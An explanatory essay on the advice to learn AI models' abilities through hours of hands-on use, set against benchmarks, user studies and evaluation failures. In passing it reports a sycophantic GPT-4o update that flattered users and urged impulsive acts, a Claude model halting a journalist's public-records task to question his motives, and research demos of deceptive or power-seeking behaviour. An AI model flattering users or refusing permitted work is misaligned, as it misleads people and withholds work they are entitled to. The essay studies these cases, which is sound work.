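# The advice to learn what AI models can do by using them extensively

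## What the advice says and where it comes from

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, and a number of AI safety researchers advise anyone who studies artificial intelligence to spend many hours using the strongest current models rather than relying only on papers and test scores. These are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and is not a computer scientist, mostly addresses managers, teachers and office workers, and suggests about ten hours of use. Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda have given versions of the advice to researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

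They all recommend working with a model directly, either on one's own tasks or to probe its behaviour, rather than reading about it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, and which models qualify changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led alone from early 2023 to early 2024. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) counts twenty models that have held the lead since then and 180 that now do better than GPT-4 did at its release, including nineteen that can run on a phone.

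A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An old favourite of Mollick's is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search. In a 2025 interview, The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #1,065*, he said that PhD students with Google and half an hour or more per question got about 31% right outside their own field and about 82% inside it. Models went from roughly 35% to roughly 85% in under a year. Because the tasks and scoring stay fixed, anyone can repeat the comparison. But a benchmark is not very informative once models can do nearly everything on it. Mollick describes this happening to what used to be the most famous chart in AI, from the evaluation group METR. It tracked the length of the jobs, in human working time, that a model could finish at least half the time. The figure climbed from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours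 in April 2026. After that, METR said its methods could no longer measure it accurately.

A vibe test is an informal judgment of a model, based on trying it on tasks of one's own choosing. For years, Mollick has run one by asking image and video generators for an otter on an airplane using wifi. He keeps the prompt the same, so the test is somewhat repeatable, like a benchmark, but he judges the results only by eye. In October 2026 he declared that models could now pass this test too.

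The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary of AI ability, where a model does one task well and fails at another that looks equally hard. Mollick explained around the start of 2025, in the Masters of Scale interview *Your ‘AI crisis’ is totally normal but you’ll be fine*, that he came up with the phrase for a paper on Boston Consulting Group. He gave The Art of Manliness an example about strawberries. A model could write a decent sonnet about them in which every line began with a vowel and one line was about space travel, but it failed when asked to write a sentence about strawberries of exactly 25 words or to count the r's in "strawberry". Models stopped failing the letter-counting test in January 2025.

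Most of the case for hands-on use rests on the jaggedness of AI models' abilities, which don't decline smoothly as tasks get harder. A few scores on hard tasks are therefore a poor guide to how a model does on easier ones, so someone has to try the particular task.

### Where the ten hours come from

The idea slightly predates the 10-hour figure. At the end of 2023, Mollick asked audiences for a show of hands and found that nearly everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT but almost no one had used GPT-4. On 9 March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog Mollick's remark that much less than 20% of the people he spoke to had tried a model of GPT-4's class, and under 5% had spent "the required 10 hours to know how they tick." Mollick was describing groups of executives and scientists, and one group of accomplished people in Silicon Valley.

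His first book on the subject came out that spring. Its first rule is "always invite AI to the table", which means trying a model on every task at work, such as summarizing meetings, generating ideas, filling out forms and discussing strategy. The other rules are to stay the human in the loop, to treat the AI like a person (while telling it what kind of person to be), and to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. In another remark that Willison kept, from June, Mollick said that readers named the first rule more than any other as the one that had affected them.

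Mollick recommends ten hours of practice in his talks, interviews and newsletter, but in the introduction to *Co-Intelligence* he gives the requirement as "at least three sleepless nights". After a few hours of use, he writes, a person realizes that the software does not act the way computers are supposed to act, and then lies awake wondering about jobs and children. His own sleepless nights began just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when he typed in one paragraph asking for a negotiation teacher and got a working simulation that did, by his estimate, 80 percent of what had taken his team months. The sleepless nights refer to this shock, which can come early, rather than to an amount of practice.

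Mollick has been inconsistent about how firm the ten-hour figure is. In March 2024 he described the hours as "required". In June he told Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets, that ten hours was "my loose rule of thumb" for how long it takes to "kind of get it". That November he wrote "10 or so hours" in *Getting started with AI*, a post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He called it "my threshold" on Masters of Scale and the "magic number" on The Art of Manliness. The June wording is the accurate one, because ten hours is a teacher's estimate of how long beginners take to get past their first confusion. Mollick does not present it as an experimental result.

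The November post does start with an experiment, but one that tested a different point. Doctors who used GPT-4 to help with diagnosis did no better than doctors who worked without it, and both groups did worse than ChatGPT alone. Mollick gives two reasons. People dislike taking instructions from a machine that contradicts them, so the doctors overruled correct answers. Most of them also treated the model as a search engine and sent it narrow questions. Only a fraction realized they could paste in the entire case history and ask for a full assessment. The study is decent evidence that people new to these systems miss much of the benefit, but it is not evidence that ten hours of use would have fixed the doctors' problem, let alone taught them when to overrule the model.

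### The conditions

Mollick thinks the ten hours have to be spent with an advanced model. On the podcast Coaching for Leaders (2024), he divided the public into people who had used the best paid models a great deal and people who had spent an hour or a few on a free one, and said the second group could not see what the fuss was about. In December 2023, he had complained that AI drew "a shrug" from so many people because OpenAI gave away the weaker model. He told The Art of Manliness in 2025 that anyone whose impression dated from 12 or 18 months earlier was remembering mistakes that newer models no longer made.

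Mollick also wants people to begin in their own field, on tasks that matter to them. Models produce hallucinations, errors that look just like correct answers, such as an invented quotation from Abraham Lincoln or a plausible book that its supposed author never wrote. An expert can quickly spot errors that someone outside the field has no easy way to detect. Using real work also helps beginners, who often can't think of anything to ask when they sit down to "try AI." The simplest way to put in the hours is to do one's job with the model, within ethical and legal limits. Mollick, for example, believes AI grades better than most teaching assistants, but he does not let it grade his students because he thinks he owes them his own reading.

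One Useful Thing advises most people not to start with prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to get better results. Mollick argues that it puts beginners off and that researchers still disagree about its foundations. He suggests treating the model as an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations, which means giving it background, saying exactly what is wanted, and asking again when the answer is poor. He makes an exception for people writing prompts for others to use, for use at scale, or for tasks where accuracy is critical, a group that includes many researchers who test models.

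The advice rests on the claim that even AI developers don't know how useful their models are for a given job. Mollick told Stanford Seed that no instruction manual exists, not even a secret one at OpenAI, and that nobody at the company has checked how well its model helps a small business in Sierra Leone. His argument is persuasive about particular jobs but weaker about the models in general, since developers can run tests that customers can't. It still supports his conclusion that people have to find out for themselves, through what he calls "disciplined experimentation".

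The word "disciplined" gets less attention than the ten hours, and he has said relatively little about what it involves. He did make a concrete suggestion in July 2024, which was that people and organizations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do in their own experiments, and try them again whenever a new model appears. His example was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery for a person to solve. Keeping such a list makes the ten hours more of a habit than a one-time course, and gives people a record to check their memories against.

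### How the advice stands in 2026

Much of what a user learned from ten hours with GPT-4 in 2024 is now out of date, and Mollick's recent writing emphasizes what the user already knows more than the time spent. His second book, *Co-Existence* (Mollick, 2026), published in October, still centres on the jagged frontier. The book's official page gives the familiar reason for hands-on use, that readers must learn to draw the map for their own work because nobody can give it to them, but doesn't specify a number of hours.

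A month before the book came out, Mollick (2026) argued in *The Overhang* that people, himself included, barely use the abilities of existing models and often do not understand them well. He had not known that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, could operate Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, until he asked for a book trailer and it built an animated scene there, with script, voices and music, in 45 minutes. The episode supports the case for hands-on use, because he discovered an ability he had not thought to look for. It also shows how incomplete even a very experienced user's knowledge can be, since Mollick had by then been experimenting with these systems for nearly four years.

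In the same essay he makes the condition about expertise stricter, calling deep knowledge of a subject "the only way to truly understand the shape of the Jagged Frontier", since only experts can see the pattern of successes and failures, and only in their own area. In 2024 he treated one's own field as the convenient place to start. If the stronger claim is right, users can reliably judge quality almost only in their own field, and an AI researcher is no better placed than other non-experts to judge a model's legal briefs or its chemistry.

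By November the errors had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the company Anthropic, and called it almost an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He wrote that its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, "which makes it harder to describe" them. For example, he asked it for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with other advanced models, and found no major mistakes. Still, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes when Mollick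 complained, but fixed none unprompted. He could not decide whether he had found a weakness, a difference in taste, or a fault in his own instructions.

That uncertainty somewhat weakens the 2024 method, because "Start where you can spot the mistakes" works best when the models make mistakes that users can spot. The examples on the *Co-Existence* page, such as failing to count the objects in a picture reliably, are older, more obvious mistakes. Mollick handed in the draft in April 2026, and the models have advanced since then.

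The meaning of "use" has also changed. Ten hours of use in 2024 meant ten hours of typing, reading and correcting. A user in late 2026 often gives a job to an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, and returns to a finished product. Mollick calls this way of working "the conjurer" and warns that people lose control over what the AI does to get its results. For example, he did not quite know how the model was making his trailer. Such a user sees many more results per hour than before, but much less of how the model reached them.

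### Three aims in one piece of advice

Mollick has described three different benefits of spending ten hours using AI models. In March 2024 he told audiences that the hours would show them how the models "tick". He told readers of One Useful Thing that they would get a natural sense of how AI fits into their work and life, and he told Masters of Scale that the reason to spend the hours was to learn the shape of the jagged frontier. The three aims are to understand how models behave, to become a productive user, and to know what models can do now. These differences hardly matter to a manager, but they matter to a researcher, because a person can achieve any one of the aims and still be badly wrong about the others.

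You can tell whether someone has become a productive user by comparing the speed and quality of their work with and without the model, as the diagnosis study did with its doctors.

One success proves that a model can do a task at all, which is how Mollick learned what a model could do with Blender. A failure proves little, because a better request might have worked. To find out how often a model succeeds, someone has to run the task many times and score the results.

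Claims about behaviour concern what a model does with an unclear instruction or a senseless request, and when it refuses. Hands-on use can turn up striking cases. Mollick told Masters of Scale about a data journalist who had Claude reading public records of political donations. After a couple of pages, Claude stopped and objected that it did not know what he wanted the addresses for. Mollick also looks for such cases deliberately. He once pressed a model to remove the word "squid" from *All Quiet on the Western Front*, where the word does not appear. Ten hours of using a model for one's job would never produce that request, and a single strange reply may be chance, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. A claim about behaviour therefore requires repeated probes across many situations, including some that ordinary work never reaches. A claim about ability requires scored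 attempts, and a claim about productivity requires a comparison of finished work.

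## The case for learning from direct use

### Ideas about what to study

Supporters of hands-on use say that knowing the models well gives researchers good ideas for what to test, which they need before they can run a model through hundreds of scored attempts. Buck Shlegeris (2022) made this argument in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* by comparing AI research with the study of the human mind. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, is a bit like neuroscience. But psychologists also learn a lot about people just by watching what they do. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted more people to study language models in a similar way, through black-box investigation, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

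He suggested four activities:

- Spend a lot of time with the models, write text with their help, and learn their quirks and what they know.
- Run specific experiments, such as checking whether a model correctly continues "Grass is green, egg yolk is" or knows the population of San Francisco, preferably on models of several sizes.
- Take a passage, change parts of it, and see how the model's predictions change. This helps to show whether the model is making sense of the text or relying on a shortcut.
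- Look for fairly natural text that makes a model do something really weird.

In a comment under the post, Shlegeris said he cared about questions such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens ago than one from 50 tokens ago (a token is a word or part of one). A person might think of that question after weeks of playing with a model, but would need an experiment to answer it.

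Shlegeris expected interpretability researchers to benefit first. He was mostly working with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found the work much easier when he already had a behaviour to explain and some idea of how the model produced it. Someone who had spent months using the same model could supply both. He also wanted help with "scary demos", in which researchers get a model to show a small-scale version of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour they fear from future systems. Designing these demos requires knowing well how models respond to different prompts. So does adversarial training, where people search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. Shlegeris thought it was worth having people help with that search, but he did not want to rely on them to solve the whole problem.

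All of these benefits were predictions. Shlegeris called the plan "weird but good" and did not point to a discovery that had come from it. His readers soon suggested ways to test whether an investigator's intuitions were any good.

The models have also changed a great deal. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 continued whatever text they received, which is why the egg yolk question takes the form it does. Current models answer questions, reason in writing before they answer, and work through long jobs as agents. Knowing GPT-2's quirks doesn't help much in predicting what an agent will do in its third hour of work. But researchers can still use the same methods, such as changing one detail of a request and comparing the results, or hunting for strange failures. Shlegeris also guessed that people would be able to partly understand even very powerful AIs, because these might communicate in ordinary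 language or keep notes that people could inspect. Reasoning models have since given researchers more of this kind of text to study. Neel Nanda has pointed out that a researcher can delete a sentence from a model's written reasoning and have the model carry on from there.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

Supporters of hands-on use think people learn elicitation mainly by practising it. Elicitation means getting a model to show the abilities it has, through prompts, tools, context and repeated attempts. It matters a lot in safety research, because a researcher who does it badly may report that a model can't do something dangerous when it can.

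The experiment with doctors that Mollick cites is the best-known evidence that access to a model is not enough. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians at the end of 2023 and gave GPT-4 to half of them, chosen at random. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

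For each case the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored all of this. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the true effect could be nothing or a modest gain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

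A researcher had given GPT-4 the whole case and a prompt the team had refined over several rounds. The physicians got no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had used such models less than once a month or never. These differences fit the supporters' explanation well.

It is much less clear that practice would have closed the gap. Physicians who used language models more than monthly scored about 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less experienced physicians gained nothing. But only nine of the experienced physicians were in the GPT-4 group, and the interval for their gain ran from −7 to 16 points, so the trial can't separate an effect of experience from chance. It also didn't test why the physicians gained so little, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Mollick's explanations therefore remain hypotheses, as does the possibility that the physicians stuck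 to their first idea.

In a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. So doctors can benefit from a model on some kinds of work even when they get little from it on others. Another trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, starts from the prompting explanation and uses a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working with a doctor. If designers can build prompting skill into the software, doctors may not each need to learn it. This would not help safety researchers much, since they often want to elicit behaviour that nobody has built a tool for.

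Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has described learning elicitation himself. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he had not used language models much in daily life until a few months earlier, when he "started a quest to become an LLM power user". He thought most people used them too passively, for example by asking for a summary of a paper and then being unable to tell whether they had understood it. Nanda prefers to summarise the paper to the model in his own words and ask what he missed.

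When he cares about an answer, he asks all the best models, then gives one of them all the responses to assess and combine. Or he asks for a draft, a critique and a second draft in a single request and reads only the second draft. He keeps his long prompts in an app that pastes them in when he types a short code, because otherwise he wouldn't bother to use them.

He also works around sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. He presents his own writing as someone else's and asks for brutal honesty, so that criticism becomes the way to please him. The model's comments on one of his blog posts included the headings "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance".

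Nanda would not have learned any of this from a benchmark table, because a score only covers the prompts and tools that the testers chose. But he did not measure how much the tricks helped, and he said that combining several models' answers made them only "moderately better". Some of what he learned is also out of date. He described models as good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work, which was reasonable in mid-2025 but is wrong now.

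Nanda is much stricter about research findings than about everyday use. He tells newcomers to interpretability to assume by default that their research is false, because research is hard, and warns that feeling convinced of a hypothesis is very different from its being true. He advises them to explore freely until they have a hunch, then try to disprove it. Hands-on use is part of the exploring, so a supporter of learning from direct use can recommend hundreds of hours with a model without asking anyone to believe the impressions they form.

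### Published evidence goes out of date

Someone who does not use the models has to rely on published results, which can quickly stop being informative. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was a standard test of how well models do software engineering from August 2024. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the existing code and a description of something to fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

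OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and another's checked for three fixes when the description asked for one. The defective problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, a perfect model would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

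Some of the answers had also been in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for as many as 15 turns per problem, changing its approach along the way. For some tasks, all three could reproduce details of the original fix or the exact problem text. This was much like the black-box investigation Shlegeris had described, except that a model carried it out instead of a person.

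OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI later estimated in an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

Testing a model on a private task avoids some of these problems. A model can't have memorised the answer to an unpublished task, and whoever wrote the task can read the result instead of relying on an automatic test. But ordinary use would probably not have exposed the defects in SWE-bench Verified. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, looking for faults in the test rather than in the models.

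Even a well-made benchmark can run out of hard tasks, as METR's chart of job lengths eventually did. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model's time horizon on that chart would be about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. By early March the best estimate had risen from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

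METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November 2026 that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the rest of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Cost is part of the difficulty. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

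Some important work also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring this kind of work depends on experts reading what a model produces in their own field. Mollick recommends something similar, though METR's experts scored set tasks.

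Supporters' best example of a user who noticed a change quickly is Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI. The essay *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* recounts that he called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated in October 2025. He was still writing 80% of his code by hand in November, but agents wrote 80% of it in December. By late January he called this "the biggest change to my basic coding workflow in 2 decades".

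Over roughly the same period, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points. A researcher who followed only that score would have had little reason to suspect that anything had changed. METR's time horizons did reflect the acceleration, however, so the comparison is evidence against relying on a benchmark that is no longer informative, more than against benchmarks in general. Karpathy's October opinion did not last long, which is a good reason to go back to the models often rather than trust earlier conclusions.

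### Faults that no test covers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this behaviour got through the company's checks.

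The update combined several changes that had looked good individually. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of things like maths, coding and personality, as well as separate safety evaluations. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

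OpenAI chose to release an update that had good numbers, even though a few people had a bad feeling about it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. None of the evaluations that could affect the launch tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to that process and to block future launches because of qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

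In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) says he thinks the original decision came naturally to people in his field. Researchers and engineers are trained to improve measurable scores, he writes, and with so many measurements available they can easily forget what they haven't measured. He adds that a gut feeling is hard to act on because odd models are common, it is often difficult to work out what is off about them, and testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad.

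The case is good evidence that hands-on testing can catch a problem that scores miss. But the testers did not identify sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and "slightly off" was too vague to show what to fix or how serious the fault was. OpenAI also does not say how often its testers have had the same feeling about a model that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell how much weight to give the next warning.

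The users in the A/B test had hands-on experience too, and they liked the model. They probably judged it differently from the testers because the two groups were doing different things. The users were having their own conversations, and OpenAI counted their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The testers knew the company's written description of how its models should behave and were checking the model against it. Using a model and enjoying its answers is apparently not enough to reveal this sort of fault, and in this case users' approval helped cause it.

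In August and early September 2025, Claude's users noticed faults that Anthropic's tests had missed, and complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but the company eventually traced them to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could look at.

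Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes that each affected different users at different times. One was an instruction to write less, which made the code worse. Anthropic wrote that at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. It investigated only after many outside users complained, so hands-on use by people who knew the product very well had not been enough. The users were right that quality had dropped, but any who blamed the model were wrong, because Anthropic had not changed it.

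## Why personal impressions of AI models can mislead

Users sometimes notice real faults in a model, as Claude Code's users did. They also form many wrong impressions, which can feel just as convincing as the right ones. These errors come partly from simple statistics and partly from how people judge ability, how models present their answers, and which results people hear about.

### Too few tries

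Ten hours of use, at ten minutes a task, gives a user only 60 tries. If a model succeeds at 70% of the user's tasks, the success rate the user sees over 60 independent tries will usually be within about 12 percentage points of the true rate (the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60)). If the user spreads the tries evenly over six kinds of task, each kind gets ten, and the margin for each grows to about 28 points. A model that succeeds 70% of the time could then easily appear to succeed 50% or 90% of the time.

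Many people make up their minds about a model after only a few tasks. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks gets its first three right 34% of the time, and even a model that succeeds on only half gets them right 12.5% of the time.

Comparing two models takes even more work. To reliably tell a model with a 70% success rate from one with an 80% rate, a user needs about 290 tries with each, or roughly 48 hours per model. This allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one. A user can also miss rare faults, which matter a lot to a safety researcher. If a model does something alarming in 1% of tasks, a user with 60 tries has a 55% chance of never seeing it.

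Supporters of hands-on use can reply that big differences show up quickly. If one model succeeds 20% of the time and the next 90%, ten tries with each will usually reveal the difference. Users also notice things that a success rate doesn't measure. A 2026 lecture, RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week that February. Their benchmark scores were too close to show which one to use, but people found differences in usability and in behaviour over long tasks by working with them.

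The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers some theoretical support to both sides. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, joined by planks that sag more over longer gaps. If gaps of two and eight metres alternate, the average gap is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk over the longer gaps, so the gap beneath them averages 6.8 metres over the walk. An average score can therefore make a model look more reliable than its users will find it, which is a reason to try the model directly. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk over the longer ones.

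Using an idealised mathematical model, Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where an AI model is reliable when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. He calls this "a speed limit on mastery". He did not measure any users, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic of ten tries per kind of task.

### Guessing from one task to another

Nobody can try everything, so people use the answers they have seen to guess what else a model can do. Guessing this way works fairly well with humans, because someone who is good at one thing is often good at similar things. It does not work nearly as well with AI, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out.

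In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on another, which they call the "human generalization function". They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after pairs, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to arithmetic.

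Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's mind, so the team concentrated on pairs that were likely to. People's reactions were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. The predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with what eight models could do. Of the eight, GPT-4 best matched people's expectations when the imagined user would rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. When the user insisted on 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, because people who had seen it do well expected too much of it. In one case, a smaller model, Llama-2, correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic.

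The GPT-4 result is now dated, and it was never very strong. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from zero to one, so GPT-4's last place meant little. This part of the study also used a small language model trained on the survey in place of people. The evidence that people generalise in consistent ways is much better than the evidence that stronger models mislead them more.

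Seeing one answer is very different from using a model for ten hours. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave people more information than a single answer. They started with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT did better on these than the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that were hard for humans.

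In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or the AI, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The problems came in two colours. Humans got 78% of one colour right and 23% of the other, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the colour that was hard for humans. After 60 rounds, 55% of participants chose that policy when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 73% when it appeared as a plain "black box". With fewer than 60 people in each group, the difference is only just statistically significant.

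Feedback helped most people find the right answer, which gives some support to the advice to learn through practice. But a large minority still got it wrong after as many tries as ten hours would allow, even though there were only two kinds of task, marked by colour. Real work involves many more kinds of task, and they aren't labelled.

People also read too much into strange mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were odder, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the odder kind lost much more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to get a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of parents who saw the more human kind.

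Other experiments have also found that people misjudge AI models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to humans' choices than to the model's. All this work used older models, and it doesn't show how well a researcher with hundreds of hours of practice would do.

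### Style taken for ability

A model can also seem smarter because it has an appealing personality. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that vibe checks of a model's intelligence are "easily gameable" for this reason. He suspected that this explained most of the affection for one version of Claude Sonnet. He thought something similar had misled him about Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from web searches. Its summaries at first struck him as dense and intelligent, but he later decided that most of them were poor work, and the effect wore off.

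Ruthenis adds that users often supply the intelligence themselves. When a model gives a vague answer in a brainstorming or philosophical conversation, the user picks a sensible reading, steers the conversation from there, and then credits the model with an idea that was partly their own. This is a good reason to be careful about using open-ended chats to test a model. A model's personality can also win people over, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which users liked.

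Experiments with older models support part of his argument. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation expressed doubt, so a model's wording can also help them judge its answers.

But Ruthenis's own impressions misled him too. In March 2025 he thought language models were about as bad at staying on target through long tasks as they had been in the GPT-3.5 era. He apparently wrote, in a reply under *A Bear Case*, that the "tiebreaker" between optimists and pessimists was direct experience of working with the models, which had left him "thoroughly underwhelmed". METR's time horizons and the coding agents of late 2025 soon made that judgment outdated. Hands-on use can make people too pessimistic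 as well as too impressed, and guarding against a model's charm does not prevent the pessimism.

Rachel Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay on the site fast.ai, argues that impressions can mislead even in programming, where it might seem easy to tell whether something works. Vibe coding means having AI produce large amounts of code, often without anyone reading it. Thomas compares it to a slot machine that pays back 15 cents on a 20-cent bet and plays a victory tune, so the player feels like a winner despite losing five cents. In the same way, she argues, a programmer watches an agent produce a lot of code and may not find out for weeks that the code has hidden bugs or is too complicated to change.

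Thomas also thinks the programmer's sense of control is partly false. The agent offers options and the programmer picks one, but the programmer working alone might have come up with a design that wasn't among them. Her best example is the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with Claude. He felt great about quite a few of them, then realised that he wasn't using them or that they didn't work as he had expected. She also cites METR's finding that developers misjudged how much AI had affected their speed.

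Supporters can answer that Ronacher did find out, by trying to use what he had built. They can also point out that Karpathy described a huge change in his own programming at almost the same time as Thomas published her essay. Both could be right, since agents can improve a great deal while the people using them remain poor judges of their own output. The feeling of having had a productive afternoon is much weaker evidence than whether the tool is still in use a month later.

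### What a failure shows

It is easy to read too much into a disappointing result, because a better prompt might have worked. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2020, after experimenting with GPT-3's creative writing. He wrote that what matters is "whether any prompt works". He compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. A high score is hard to get by accident, but a child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail on purpose, so a low score from that child means nothing.

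The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions GPT-3 would get wrong by testing them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failed questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. OpenAI's researchers had reported a score below chance on one language benchmark, but better prompting raised it above 70%.

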